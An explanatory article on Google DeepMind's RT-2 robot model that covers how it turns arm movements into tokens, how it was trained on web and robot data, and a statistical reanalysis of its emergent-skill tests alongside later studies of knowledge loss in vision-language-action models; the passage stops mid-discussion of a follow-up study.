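# Emergent Semantic Skills in the RT-2 Robot Model

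## How RT-2 turns a vision-language model into a robot controller

RT-2 (Robotics Transformer 2) is an artificial intelligence model that controls a robot arm. Google DeepMind published it in July 2023. The team started with a model that had learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them, then trained it to produce arm movements as well. The robot then followed commands about things that were not in its training demonstrations.

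One of these commands was "move coke can to Taylor Swift". Researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside framed photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and the arm picked up the can and moved it towards Swift's photograph. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, quotes Karol Hausman, then a member of the team, on why this caused "huge, huge excitement". The robot data contained nothing about Taylor Swift, so the model had to connect her name to a face in a photograph, and the photograph to a movement that would carry the can there. Hausman said it did this "all from Internet data", which is not quite right, for reasons explained below. The largest version of RT-2 succeeded in only about half of its trials with celebrities.

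Lee says the current robotics boom began with RT-2 and reports that most of the models behind today's robots keep its basic design. In July 2026, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced a later Google DeepMind model that controls a robot from feet to fingertips, whereas RT-2 moved one arm.

### From answering questions to moving an arm

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It learns mostly from web data, such as captioned pictures and questions and answers about pictures. It represents text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers from a fixed vocabulary, and produces its output one token at a time.

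The RT-2 team started from two VLMs that Google already had. PaLI-X came in versions with 5 billion and 55 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), and PaLM-E had 12 billion. In the larger PaLI-X, a 22-billion-parameter vision network processes the image, and a 32-billion-parameter network combines the result with the text and generates the output. Google DeepMind's announcement, *RT-2*, calls these pretrained models the "backbones" of RT-2. A backbone trained further to output robot movements as well as text is a vision-language-action model (VLA), the name that Brohan, Brown and colleagues gave to the whole category in *RT-2*.

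Until then, engineers had usually divided the work between separate systems, an arrangement that Vanhoucke (2023), in *Speaking robot*, compares to a game of telephone. PaLM-E, for example, wrote instructions in English, such as "move the blue block to the left", and a smaller model turned them into motor commands. In the Coke can example, a planner can write "move the can to Taylor Swift", but the controller that has to carry this out has never learned who Taylor Swift is. RT-2 does both jobs with one model. The team wrote arm movements as strings of tokens, so the VLM could learn to produce them without any new parts, using the same weights for movement as for language.

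RT-2 controls the robot in a loop. The robot's camera takes a picture, and the system sends it to RT-2 with a question in a fixed format, such as "What action should the robot take to move coke can to Taylor Swift?" RT-2 outputs eight numbers, which software uses to move the arm slightly. Then the camera takes a new picture, and the system sends it with the same question. Lee estimates that a task like this one might take dozens of rounds. Because each command is based on a new picture, it can correct earlier errors, such as the gripper drifting to one side of the can.

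The eight numbers always come in the same order. The first is a flag for continuing or ending the task. The next three give the change in the gripper's position along the x, y and z axes, the following three give the change in its rotation about those axes, and the last sets how far the gripper extends. Brohan and colleagues define the position numbers as displacements from the gripper's current position, though Lee describes them as coordinates for the arm to reach. TensorFlow's *fractal20220817 data*, the catalogue entry for the robot dataset, also lists rotation as a commanded displacement, relative to the robot's base.

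Movement is continuous, but a model's vocabulary has a finite number of tokens, so the team divided the range of each of the seven movement values into 256 equal bins. Each bin is represented by a token, called an action token. PaLI-X's vocabulary already has a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so bin 138 could use the token "138". PaLM-E's vocabulary has no such set of number tokens, so the team reassigned its 256 least frequently used tokens to the bins. PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI, supports RT-2-style tokens today through its *ActionTokenizerBase*.

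A VLM can normally respond with any word in its vocabulary, but a robot arm cannot execute words. When prompted for a robot action, RT-2 can therefore output only valid action tokens. It can still use its full vocabulary to answer ordinary questions about images. Restricting the output to action tokens guarantees a command that the arm can execute, though the movement may still be wrong.

### Reading one command

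The team trained one PaLM-E version of RT-2 for a few hundred extra steps so that it would write a short plan in words before each action. Given a picture and asked which object might be useful for hammering a nail, this version produced the word "Rocks" and then the string 1 129 138 122 132 135 106 127.

Turning a bin number back into a movement requires the range that the 256 bins cover. If the bins run from 0 to 255 and each one stands for its midpoint, then bin *k* means

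value = low + (*k* + ½) × (high − low) / 256.

PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer* applies the midpoint rule for OpenVLA, a later VLA. Brohan and colleagues give no ranges for RT-2, so the table below uses those in *RT-1, RT-1-X, Octo Robotics Transformer Model Inference*, third-party code on PyPI for RT-2's predecessor, RT-1. The ranges are −1 to 1 for position and for the gripper, and −90 to 90 degrees for rotation. The table gives position in metres, which is an assumption.

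| Number | What it controls | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue or end | Continue (presumably) |
| 129 | Position, x | +1.2 cm |
| 138 | Position, y | +8.2 cm |
| 122 | Position, z | −4.3 cm |
| 132 | Rotation about x | +3.2° |
| 135 | Rotation about y | +5.3° |
| 106 | Rotation about z | −15.1° |
| 127 | Gripper | Middle of its range |

The gripper would travel about 9 centimetres in all, which fits Lee's description of an arm that moves a few inches at a time. The distances depend heavily on the assumed range. They would double under the settings of another RT-1 version, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which put position between −2 and 2. With either range, zero falls between bins 127 and 128, so numbers close to these mean small movements. With the ranges in the table, the bins would limit RT-2 to position steps of about 8 millimetres and angle steps of 0.7 degrees.

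### Speed

The 55-billion-parameter version issued one to three commands a second, and the 5-billion-parameter version about five. Neither the computer on a robot nor a desktop machine could run the large model fast enough, so the team ran it in a data centre on several of Google's own AI chips. The robot sent pictures and received commands over the network, and one service could control several robots.

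RT-1 issued 3 commands a second with 35 million parameters, less than 1/1,500 as many as the large RT-2. Its designers had aimed for at least that rate because they did not want the robot to be much slower than people, who took 2 to 4 seconds to carry out the same instructions. A task of thirty commands would take the large RT-2 between 10 and 30 seconds. That is tolerable for moving a can along a counter, but Brohan and colleagues expected computation to become a major bottleneck in work that needs quick reactions.

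### The robot data

RT-2 took its bins and demonstrations from RT-1, which Brohan, Brown and colleagues had presented in *RT-1* in December 2022. RT-1 is much smaller and has no VLM. An image network extracts features from the six latest camera images, based on the instruction, and a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) turns them into action tokens. RT-1 produces eleven values per step because it can also drive the robot's wheeled base. Its image network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a pretrained language encoder processes the instruction.

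RT-1 carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of a held-back set. But the held-back instructions only recombined familiar verbs and objects. If "pick up the apple" was missing from training, for example, other instructions about apples were included. A command about Taylor Swift requires knowing a name and a face that never appeared in the demonstrations.

The team spent 17 months collecting demonstrations with 13 robots from Everyday Robots, each with a jointed arm, a two-fingered gripper and a wheeled base. The robots worked in sections of office kitchen that the team called robot classrooms. A person stood within sight of the robot and steered it with two virtual-reality remotes, and software translated the remote's displacement and rotation into displacement and rotation of the gripper. The recordings therefore already had the form that RT-2 would have to output.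 The team gathered about 130,000 demonstrations and labelled each with the instruction it fulfilled.

For RT-2, Brohan and colleagues list 735 instructions in eight kinds of skill:

| Kind of skill | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Move an object near another | 337 | move pepsi can near rxbar blueberry |
| Take an object out of a receptacle and put it on the counter | 162 | pick green jalapeno chip bag from paper bowl and place on counter |
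| Pick up an object | 130 | pick iced tea can |
| Put an object into a receptacle | 84 | place brown chip bag into white bowl |
| Stand an object upright | 8 | place water bottle upright |
| Knock an object over | 8 | knock redbull can over |
| Open a drawer | 3 | open the top drawer |
| Close a drawer | 3 | close the middle drawer |

The RT-1 paper gives a total of 744 instructions because it includes nine extra ones, such as pulling a napkin out of a dispenser. The 735 instructions in the list involve little variety of movement. The top four rows make up 713 of them, and all of these consist of picking things up, moving them and putting them down. The total is large mainly because the objects vary.

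### Training on web and robot data together

To train RT-2, the team turned each step of a demonstration into a question and answer. The question was the camera picture and the instruction, and the answer was the human operator's movement, written as eight tokens. Training then raised the probability of each correct token given the question and the tokens before it, which is also how language models learn text. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning when it is applied to demonstrations, since the model learns to copy the operator.

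Brohan and colleagues used co-fine-tuning, in which every batch mixes robot data with the web data from the backbone's original training. Training only on the robot demonstrations, with their cans and chip bags, could cause the backbone to lose knowledge from its earlier training. Most of the web data came from WebLI, a collection of about 10 billion images with text in 109 languages, which its makers had filtered to the 1 billion pairs whose images and text matched best.

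The team sampled robot examples far more often than their share of the data, because a billion web examples would otherwise have crowded them out almost entirely. Robot examples made up about 50% of the training mix for PaLI-X and about 66% for PaLM-E. The 55-billion-parameter model trained for 80,000 steps of 2,048 examples each, or roughly 164 million examples, of which about 82 million would have been robot examples. The team reports that the mix gave better results in unfamiliar situations than robot data alone.

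### What each kind of data could teach

RT-2's abilities divide into semantic skills, which involve working out which object or place a command refers to, and motor skills, which are kinds of movement such as grasping, pushing or wiping. Web data could add only to the semantic skills. A caption can teach the model what Taylor Swift looks like, but it contains no gripper displacements, so it cannot teach the model how to move a can. The model depended on the demonstrations for its motor skills.

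Brohan and colleagues made the same distinction. They expected concepts, but not new motions, to carry over from the web data, and they report that RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding one, or grasping an object by its handle. Vanhoucke was less careful when he announced the model publicly, saying that RT-2 had an idea of how to throw away trash without having been trained to do it. The robot data already included picking up objects and putting them into receptacles, so the new part was recognising that a banana peel or an empty chip bag is trash.

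Hausman's phrase "all from Internet data" needs the same correction. The model learned the name and the face from the web, but it learned how to move the can to the photograph from people operating robots by remote control in an office kitchen. They had demonstrated "move this object near that one" with hundreds of pairs of groceries.

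## What the authors called emergent and how they tested it

RT-2 learned concepts from the web and movements from robot demonstrations. Brohan and colleagues wanted to know whether the web knowledge could give the robot capabilities beyond those in the demonstrations. They call such capabilities emergent "in the sense that they emerge by transferring Internet-scale pretraining". A capability is emergent in this sense if the robot shows it, the robot data lacks it, and it came from web pretraining. The definition does not depend on model size, although researchers who study language models often call an ability emergent when small models lack it and large ones have it.

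They also wrote, "We do not expect such transfer to enable new robotic motions". They did expect concepts such as nouns and relations between objects to transfer, even if no demonstration had involved them.

It is easy to check that the robot data contains no examples of Taylor Swift, but harder to show that web pretraining produced RT-2's emergent skills, because the large RT-2 is also far bigger than RT-1. The team's main test of emergence used 38 commands to measure what the robot could do. Evidence about the cause comes mainly from ablations, in which the team changed the training and measured the effect.

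### The 38 commands

The commands fall into three categories: symbol understanding, reasoning and person recognition. The team divided these further into nine groups.

| Category | Group | Commands | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Letters and numbers | 3 | move coke can near X; move coke can near 3 |
| Symbols | Pictures | 4 | move apple to tree; move apple to matching card |
| Symbols | Pictures, with a position | 3 | put coke can close to dog; push coke can on top of heart |
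| Reasoning | Maths | 4 | move banana to 2; move banana near the answer of three times two |
| Reasoning | Logos | 5 | move cup to youtube; move cup to a search engine |
| Reasoning | Nutrition | 5 | pick a healthy drink; pick up a salty snack |
| Reasoning | Colours and languages | 8 | move apple to cup with same color; mueve la manzana al vaso verde |
| People | Celebrities | 3 | move coke can to tom cruise |
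| People | Appearance | 3 | move coke can to person with glasses |

Commands within a group can differ a lot in difficulty. "Move banana to 2" requires only recognising a numeral, while "three times two" requires working out the answer and then finding it on the table. In the logo group, "google" and "a search engine" presumably refer to the same logo, first by name and then by what the company does. Five of the eight commands about colours and languages are partly or wholly in Spanish, German or French. The other three are in English and concern matching colours. These are closer to the robot data, because the demonstrations already included instructions such as "place brown chip bag into white bowl".

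Each model attempted each command five times, for 190 trials per model. The team ran four models one after another in the same conditions, so a change in lighting or a badly placed cup would affect all of them. Two were versions of RT-2, one built on the larger PaLI-X and one on PaLM-E. The others were RT-1 and VC-1, a vision network pretrained for robotics. VC-1 cannot process instructions, so the team added a language encoder and connected both to RT-1's action decoder. All four models learned from the same robot demonstrations.

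In the team's earlier tests, a baseline called MOO beat VC-1 by 75% to 63% on familiar tasks and by 35% to 10% on average with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. Brohan and colleagues nonetheless describe RT-1 and VC-1 as the top two baselines from those tests. MOO uses a VLM to mark the object that a command refers to. Without it, the team compared RT-2 only with models that had no VLM, which therefore had little chance of connecting Taylor Swift's name to her face. Including MOO would have revealed more about RT-2's particular design.

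### The results

These are the average success rates that Brohan and colleagues report:

| Model | Symbols | Reasoning | People | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, PaLI-X version (55 billion parameters) | 82% | 46% | 53% | 60% |
| RT-2, PaLM-E version (12 billion parameters) | 36% | 43% | 43% | 40% |
| RT-1 | 16% | 16% | 20% | 17% |
| VC-1 | 11% | 10% | 13% | 11% |

Both versions of RT-2 beat both older models in every category. The team reports that the best version scored more than three times as high as RT-1. That is true of the overall average, but the ratio is about five for symbols and slightly under three each for reasoning and people.

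The overall column is an average of the three category averages, so the six commands about people count as much as the 22 reasoning commands. It is also hard to judge a percentage without knowing the number of trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing robots, shows that the same two success rates can support very different conclusions depending on how many trials lie behind them. Here the counts are easy to recover. The number of trials in each group is five times the number of commands, and every reported percentage corresponds to a whole number of successes:

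| Group | Trials | PaLI-X version | PaLM-E version | RT-1 | VC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and numbers | 15 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Pictures | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Pictures, with a position | 15 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths | 20 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Logos | 25 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Nutrition | 25 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Colours and languages | 40 | 23 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Celebrities | 15 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
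| Appearance | 15 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 190 | 109 | 76 | 34 | 22 |

Groups of 15 to 40 trials are normal for the field. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual range for robot arms at 10 to 60. Because the groups are small, results for any single group need careful interpretation.

### Did RT-2 recognise Taylor Swift?

The PaLI-X version's 53% on celebrities is 8 successes in 15 trials. A 95% confidence interval gives a rough range for the success rate that a much longer test would find. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is

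(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of trials and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 8/15 and *n* = 15, it runs from about 30% to 75%.

That range includes 33%, the success rate expected of a robot that can't recognize the celebrities and carries the can to one of the three photographs at random. A robot that always went to the same photograph would also score 33%, since the three commands name each celebrity once. Brohan and colleagues report no chance baseline. A random chooser would get 8 or more out of 15 about 9% of the time, so the PaLI-X result is only suggestive. The PaLM-E version got 5 out of 15, exactly the chance score.

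A later rerun of the task was inconclusive. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports five trials per model with photographs of three celebrities. RT-2-X, a version of RT-2 trained on data from more kinds of robot, succeeded three times. OpenVLA and RT-1-X, which has no VLM backbone, each succeeded twice. Random choice would produce three or more successes in five trials about 21% of the time.

There is a good argument on RT-2's side, however. The 33% baseline assumes that the arm always delivers the can to some photograph, and a real robot sometimes drops it or stops short. If RT-2 did this often, its 8 successes would be better evidence of recognition than they look. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) deals with the problem by treating the success rate as the product of two rates, one for recognising the target and one for carrying out the movement. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSemanticBench*,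 go a step further and correct for chance as well. Their simulated robot has to answer a multiple-choice question by grasping one of several blocks, and they compute

score = (T/G − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N),

where *T* is the rate of grasping the right block, *G* the rate of grasping any answer block and *N* the number of choices. Zero means random choice and 1 means that every grasp was of the right block.

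For the celebrity test, with photographs in place of blocks, the formula gives 0.3 if the arm reached a photograph in all 15 trials, 0.5 if it reached one in 12, and 1 if it reached one only in the 8 that succeeded. The published numbers are consistent with all three cases. The correction can change a score greatly. π0, a later VLA, picked the right answer to school maths problems in 25.8% of trials with four blocks on the table, and its corrected score was 0.01.

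RT-1 cannot serve as the missing chance baseline, because it often scored below chance. It failed all 25 logo trials. If the counter held the three logos that the commands seem to refer to, a robot that always took the cup to the same logo would have succeeded at least five times. RT-1 probably failed to bring the cup to any logo in most trials, so an inability to recognize brands doesn't fully explain its score of zero.

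The evidence for symbols is much stronger. The PaLI-X version succeeded in 14 of 15 trials with letters and numbers, and in 14 of 15 with pictures and positions. A robot choosing at random would do that well only about once in 2,000 sets of 15 trials, even with just two symbols to choose from. "Move coke can near X" is a better demonstration that the robot understood something new than the more famous Taylor Swift example.

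### Small gaps and large ones

Brohan and colleagues point to maths, where the smaller PaLM-E version scored 35% and the PaLI-X version 25%. They attribute this to PaLM-E's pretraining data, which they say made it better at calculation. But each model had only 20 trials, so the difference is 7 successes against 5. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about three out of five such tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per model. The same calculation for 25% and 35% gives about 330. The explanation may be right, but the test gives little evidence that the two models differ in maths.

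Over all 190 trials, the PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded 109 times (57%) and RT-1 succeeded 34 times (18%). The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 31 to 48 percentage points.

This calculation treats the 190 trials as independent, but they were not, because the five attempts at each command were similar. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly argues that the sample size for a claim about new objects is the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. For a claim about new commands, the sample size should therefore be 38. In the worst case, where repeated attempts add no information, the comparison shrinks to about 22 successes against 7 out of 38, and the interval widens to between 20 and 59 points, which is still far from zero. The PaLI-X version also beat RT-1 in all nine groups. RT-2 could clearly do something with these commands that RT-1 could not, even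 if the result for any one group is uncertain.

The PaLI-X version of RT-2 had 33 more successes than the PaLM-E version, a gap that chance alone would also be unlikely to produce. Symbol tasks accounted for 23 of those 33. The two versions performed similarly on tasks involving reasoning and recognizing people, despite their difference in model size.

### How the team chose the commands

In the announcement, Brohan and colleagues explain that they "first searched for tasks" that would need both web knowledge and the robot's own experience, and then defined the three categories. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a capability exists. But the 60% is a success rate on commands chosen for that purpose, so it does not estimate how often RT-2 would follow an unfamiliar request from someone in a kitchen.

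The search could also have favoured the PaLI-X version, which the team used for its early exploration. The team does not say how many commands it tried and dropped, or whether it chose the 38 from those that had gone well. If it did, the PaLI-X version's scores and its lead over the other three models are somewhat inflated. The low score in maths suggests that the team did not simply keep the successes.

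Several of the best-known examples, including "pick up the bag about to fall off the table" and "put strawberry into the correct bowl", are not among the 38 commands. No command in the list involves picking up the smallest or largest object either, though the paper's abstract mentions it. Brohan and colleagues give no success rates for these tasks, so the examples show only that the robot managed each one at least once.

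Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, call earlier tests of this kind, including RT-2's, "limited in scope". They adapt questions from existing VLM benchmarks instead of inventing commands. Their test has 1,720 questions in 12 categories, including celebrities, and a simulated robot answers each by placing a cube on one of two pictures. Every question runs twice with the pictures swapped, to detect a robot that always goes to the left. Scores close to 50% count as no evidence of usable knowledge, and how close depends on the number of questions in the category. A test like this could have settled whether RT-2 recognised celebrities, though only in simulation.

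### Writing a plan before acting

Some commands require an intermediate conclusion. For example, a robot asked to fetch something for hammering a nail has to work out that a rock would do. Language models often handle such problems better if they write out their reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. RT-2 normally goes straight from the instruction to action tokens, without a step for writing out its reasoning.

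For the version that plans in words, the team added a "Plan" step to the robot data. In one training example, the instruction is "I'm hungry" and the plan is "pick rxbar chocolate", followed by the action tokens. Prompting alone might not have worked, since *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) notes that it usually fails to draw reasoning out of vision-language-action models.

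In one of Brohan and colleagues' examples, the model answered "Rocks" to the question about the nail, and the robot then picked one up. For "I am sleepy, bring me a drink to help", the plan was to pick up a can of Red Bull. For "Move the green objects together", the plan was "move green can near green rice chip bag". Most of the plans turn an unusual request into the kind of instruction that the operators had demonstrated and the model had been trained on, such as picking up one object or moving it near another.

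Brohan and colleagues give these only as examples, without success rates, numbers of trials, or a comparison with the same model without a plan. Readers therefore can't tell how often the robot would choose the rock or whether the written plan helped. The Red Bull example is also a weaker case of emergence than it seems, because the model had trained on "I'm hungry" followed by a plan to fetch a snack, and inferring a drink from "I am sleepy" differs little from that.

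A year later, *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) tested a different VLA, based on OpenVLA, with 314 trials per model. One version wrote only a plan of sub-tasks, much like RT-2's. From a familiar camera angle, it succeeded in 48% of trials, against 44% for the same model without reasoning, a difference within the margin of error. From an unfamiliar angle, it succeeded in 48%, against 30%. Another version also wrote down the next movement, the position of the gripper and the locations of the objects, and it succeeded in 66% of trials from the familiar angle and 64% from the unfamiliar one. It did much better than the others on some requests that, like the one for a drink, do not name the object. For "Put the edible object in the bowl", seen from the familiar angle, it succeeded in 88% of trials, while the version with only a plan managed 25%, no better than the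 model without reasoning. These figures probably come from eight trials each, but they suggest that a written plan helps little unless the model also connects it to the camera image.

A robot model can write a sensible plan and then move sensibly without the plan having guided the movement. *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in simulation. When a model generated both its reasoning and its actions one token at a time, as RT-2 does, adding the reasoning lowered its success rate from 85.5% to 81.3%. The researchers also trained a model with a modified design to imitate written reasoning, then changed the simulated dynamics. Its success rate fell by 32.0 points, almost the same as the 31.6 points lost by a model without reasoning. Further training that rewarded completed tasks reduced the loss to 24.4 points, and hiding the reasoning from this model raised the loss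 to 27.7 points. The written reasoning therefore affected this model's actions, but it accounted for only part of the improvement.

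## How much comes from web knowledge, and how much survives robot training

RT-2 clearly beat RT-1 on the 38 commands, but this comparison cannot show how much of the advantage came from web knowledge, because RT-2 is also far larger and has a different architecture, and even RT-1 had some pretraining. Measuring the effect of web knowledge requires an experiment that changes only the pretraining. Brohan and colleagues ran one, but with different commands.

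### Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms

The other tests used plain commands such as "pick banana" and "move apple near stapler" in situations that the robot data did not cover. These involved new objects, new backgrounds or new environments, each with an easy and a hard version. The hard objects included an egg separator and a chew toy. The easy new environment was a kitchen sink, and the hard one was an office desk with monitors. The table gives success rates in percent, with the easy version first.

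| Model | Trained tasks | New objects | New backgrounds | New environments | Average of the six new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, PaLI-X version (55 billion) | 91 | 70 / 62 | 96 / 48 | 63 / 35 | 62 |
| RT-2, PaLM-E version (12 billion) | 93 | 84 / 76 | 75 / 71 | 36 / 33 | 62 |
| MOO | 75 | 58 / 48 | 38 / 41 | 19 / 3 | 35 |
| RT-1 | 92 | 31 / 43 | 71 / 9 | 26 / 14 | 32 |

RT-1 did as well as RT-2 on the trained tasks, so RT-2's extra parameters did not make it generally better at moving the arm. RT-2 did better only when something was unfamiliar, which is what we would expect if web knowledge was responsible. But a bigger network might also handle unfamiliar scenes better for reasons unrelated to web knowledge.

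MOO, which uses a VLM to mark the target object for a controller like RT-1's, succeeded with easy new objects 58% of the time, against RT-1's 31%, although it did worse than RT-1 in new environments. Knowing which object a name refers to probably explains part of RT-2's gain as well. Pretrained vision without a VLM did not help. In the new conditions, VC-1 averaged only 10% and R3M, a similar network that learned from videos of human activity, averaged 12%. But both were also worse at the trained tasks, so they are poor evidence about the effect of knowledge.

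Brohan and colleagues caution in a footnote that PaLM-E's original training data included robot images, with questions about planning, that can resemble the scenes in these tests. Those examples contained no arm movements, but they may have made some of the "new" surroundings less new to the PaLM-E version of RT-2.

### Training without the web

To separate the effects of pretraining and size, the team trained several variants of the PaLI-X version and repeated the tests on new objects, backgrounds and environments.

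| Size | Training | New objects | New backgrounds | New environments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | From scratch, robot data only | 0 / 10 | 46 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| 5 billion | Pretrained, then robot data only | 24 / 38 | 79 / 50 | 36 / 23 | 42 |
| 5 billion | Pretrained, then co-fine-tuned | 60 / 38 | 67 / 29 | 44 / 24 | 44 |
| 55 billion | Pretrained, then robot data only | 60 / 62 | 75 / 38 | 57 / 19 | 52 |
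| 55 billion | Pretrained, then co-fine-tuned | 70 / 62 | 96 / 48 | 63 / 35 | 63 |

(The last row is the same model as in the previous table. Its six scores average 62.3, which the paper gives as 62 in one place and 63 in another.)

With size and architecture fixed, pretraining raised the average from 9% to 42%. This is the best evidence for the team's causal claim, but it probably overstates the contribution of web knowledge. The 5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch did much worse than RT-1, which learned from the same demonstrations with 35 million parameters. A network that large apparently cannot learn to control a robot well from this amount of data alone. Pretraining therefore supplied a network that could already process images and sentences, which is more basic than knowing facts about the world.

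A later experiment with π0 supports the same conclusion. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares copies of π0 with the same architecture but different starting weights. Even on simulated tasks for which the robot had demonstrations, the copy that started from the pretrained VLM PaliGemma averaged 89.9%, while the copy trained from scratch averaged 65.5%.

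The case for co-fine-tuning is weaker. Co-fine-tuning raised average success by about ten points at 55 billion parameters and only two at 5 billion. Judging by the percentages, the samples were small, such as 21 trials for hard objects and 24 for easy backgrounds, so each difference between averages has a 95% margin of roughly nine points either way. The ten-point gain is just outside that margin, and the two-point gain is well inside it. At 5 billion parameters, co-fine-tuning raised success on easy new objects from 24% to 60%, but success on hard backgrounds fell from 50% to 29%. Brohan and colleagues conclude that co-fine-tuning improves generalization at either size, but the 5-billion-parameter results don't support that conclusion.

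The team did not test any of these variants on the symbol, reasoning and person commands. Nobody has measured, for example, whether RT-2 would still take the can to the letter X if the web data were left out of its robot training. There is little doubt that this skill came from web data, since no demonstration involved moving things to letters and the web data is the only plausible place RT-2 could have learned letters. It is still unknown how much of the backbone's knowledge RT-2 kept.

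### What later robots still know

Robot training can destroy knowledge as well as put it to use. Training a model to predict arm movements changes its weights, which may erase what its backbone had learned about faces or road signs. This loss is known as forgetting. The broadest test of it in robots that act is Act2Answer, by Kachaev and colleagues, in which a simulated arm answers questions by placing a cube on one of two pictures.

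A typical command is "Put the cube on the picture of sheep". The movement is deliberately easy, so that failures are more likely to come from choosing the wrong picture than from moving the cube badly.

Most categories have 300 trials, counting both left-right layouts of each question, so scores between about 44% and 56% are indistinguishable from guessing. The celebrity category has 140 trials, which widens that range to 42% to 58%. The table shows eight of the 12 categories. Prismatic, the backbone of OpenVLA, answered in text.

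| Category | Prismatic (VLM) | OpenVLA | π0 | SpatialVLA | InternVLA-M1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96% | 89% | 86% | 87% | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Shape | 85% | 64% | 49% | 83% | 66% | 82% | 81% |
| Celebrities | 99% | 50% | 38% | 55% | 52% | 68% | 94% |
| Animals and plants | 82% | 52% | 45% | 49% | 58% | 56% | 77% |
| Public signs | 75% | 49% | 46% | 51% | 54% | 64% | 88% |
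| Traffic signs | 76% | 46% | 48% | 57% | 53% | 57% | 80% |
| Telling the time | 96% | 49% | 48% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 77% |
| Counting | 52% | 48% | 50% | 52% | 48% | 48% | 51% |

Knowledge of colour survived in every VLA. The lowest score was 82%, from a copy of OpenVLA with extra training on a small set of pick-and-place demonstrations. On celebrities, however, OpenVLA scored exactly 50%, compared with 99% for its backbone. π0's 38% is too low to come from guessing between the two pictures, so it must often have missed both or favoured the wrong one. It may have had trouble following the command, so its score is weak evidence of whether it recognised the faces.

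Magma scored 94% on celebrities in both layouts. This is much better evidence that a robot model can act on knowledge of famous faces than RT-2's 8 successes in 15 trials. Magma trained on vision-language data and robot data together, the same idea as RT-2's co-fine-tuning. But Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and InternVLA-M1 also had joint training and scored 68% and 52%. The models also differ in backbone, data and design, so the table cannot show that joint training caused Magma's lead.

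Kachaev and colleagues did not test RT-2. OpenVLA was trained almost entirely on robot data, while RT-2's training was more like Magma's, so OpenVLA's score on celebrities is weak evidence of what knowledge RT-2 lost.

The size of the loss in the newer models is uncertain too, because the VLMs took a different test, a written question about whether a picture was present and where it was. Wording alone can change the scores. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 100% to 73% on celebrities when the researchers phrased the question as an instruction to place a cube. PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, scored close to 50% in all 12 categories, including 47% on colour. It does reasonably well on ordinary questions about images, so the written test probably understated its knowledge, and its scores cannot be used to measure what π0 lost. On counting, the nine VLMs scored only 49% to 65%, so the VLAs had little counting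 ability to lose.

### Why colour survives

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, suggests an explanation. It introduced VL-Think, a test in which a simulated arm places a carrot on the board that matches a command. OpenVLA and its backbone both scored 69% on colour. The backbone scored 62% on both public signs and weather symbols, but OpenVLA scored only 24% on signs and 32% on symbols. The researchers suggest that a VLA loses knowledge of subjects missing from its robot data. Colour helps a robot find things, and robot instructions often mention it, as some of RT-2's did.

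Act2Answer supports the same pattern, but it is not independent evidence, because its questions on colour, traffic signs and public signs come from VL-Think. The explanation is still a hypothesis. Neither study tested it by adding, say, weather symbols to the robot data and checking whether knowledge of them then survived.

The VL-Think team also tried a remedy, which was to penalise OpenVLA during further training on robot data when its internal image features drifted away from those of a separate, frozen vision model. Scores rose from 69% to 82% on colour and from 40% to 48% on shape, but did not change on traffic signs and fell to 27% on weather symbols. Better image features evidently do not restore the model's knowledge of what symbols mean.

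### Knowledge that does not reach the arm

A robot that puts the cube on the wrong picture may have lost the relevant knowledge, or it may still have it and fail to use it. To tell these apart, Kachaev and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct picture from the activity of each layer of a VLA. If a probe succeeds, that layer contains information about the answer, even when the robot chooses the wrong picture.

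The middle layers often contained it, even in models that answered at chance, but the signal weakened towards the layers that produce the action. In π0, the best probe reached 65% in the backbone and 55% in the action part. Guessing gives 50%, so only about a third of the signal above chance remained. In Magma, the figures were 75% and 73%. Some of what looks like forgetting may therefore be a failure to connect knowledge to movement. The probes mostly tested things like emotions, object states and counting, so they do not show that OpenVLA still contains the knowledge needed to recognise celebrities. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

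Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, found a similar gap with a real robot. Their model, VLM2VLA, has no action tokens and instead outputs movements as ordinary text, with distances as normal numbers, so that the robot data is more like the text its backbone was trained on. They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. For comparison, they trained a second model the same way, but with rarely used tokens replacing the digits in the movements, much as in the PaLM-E version of RT-2.

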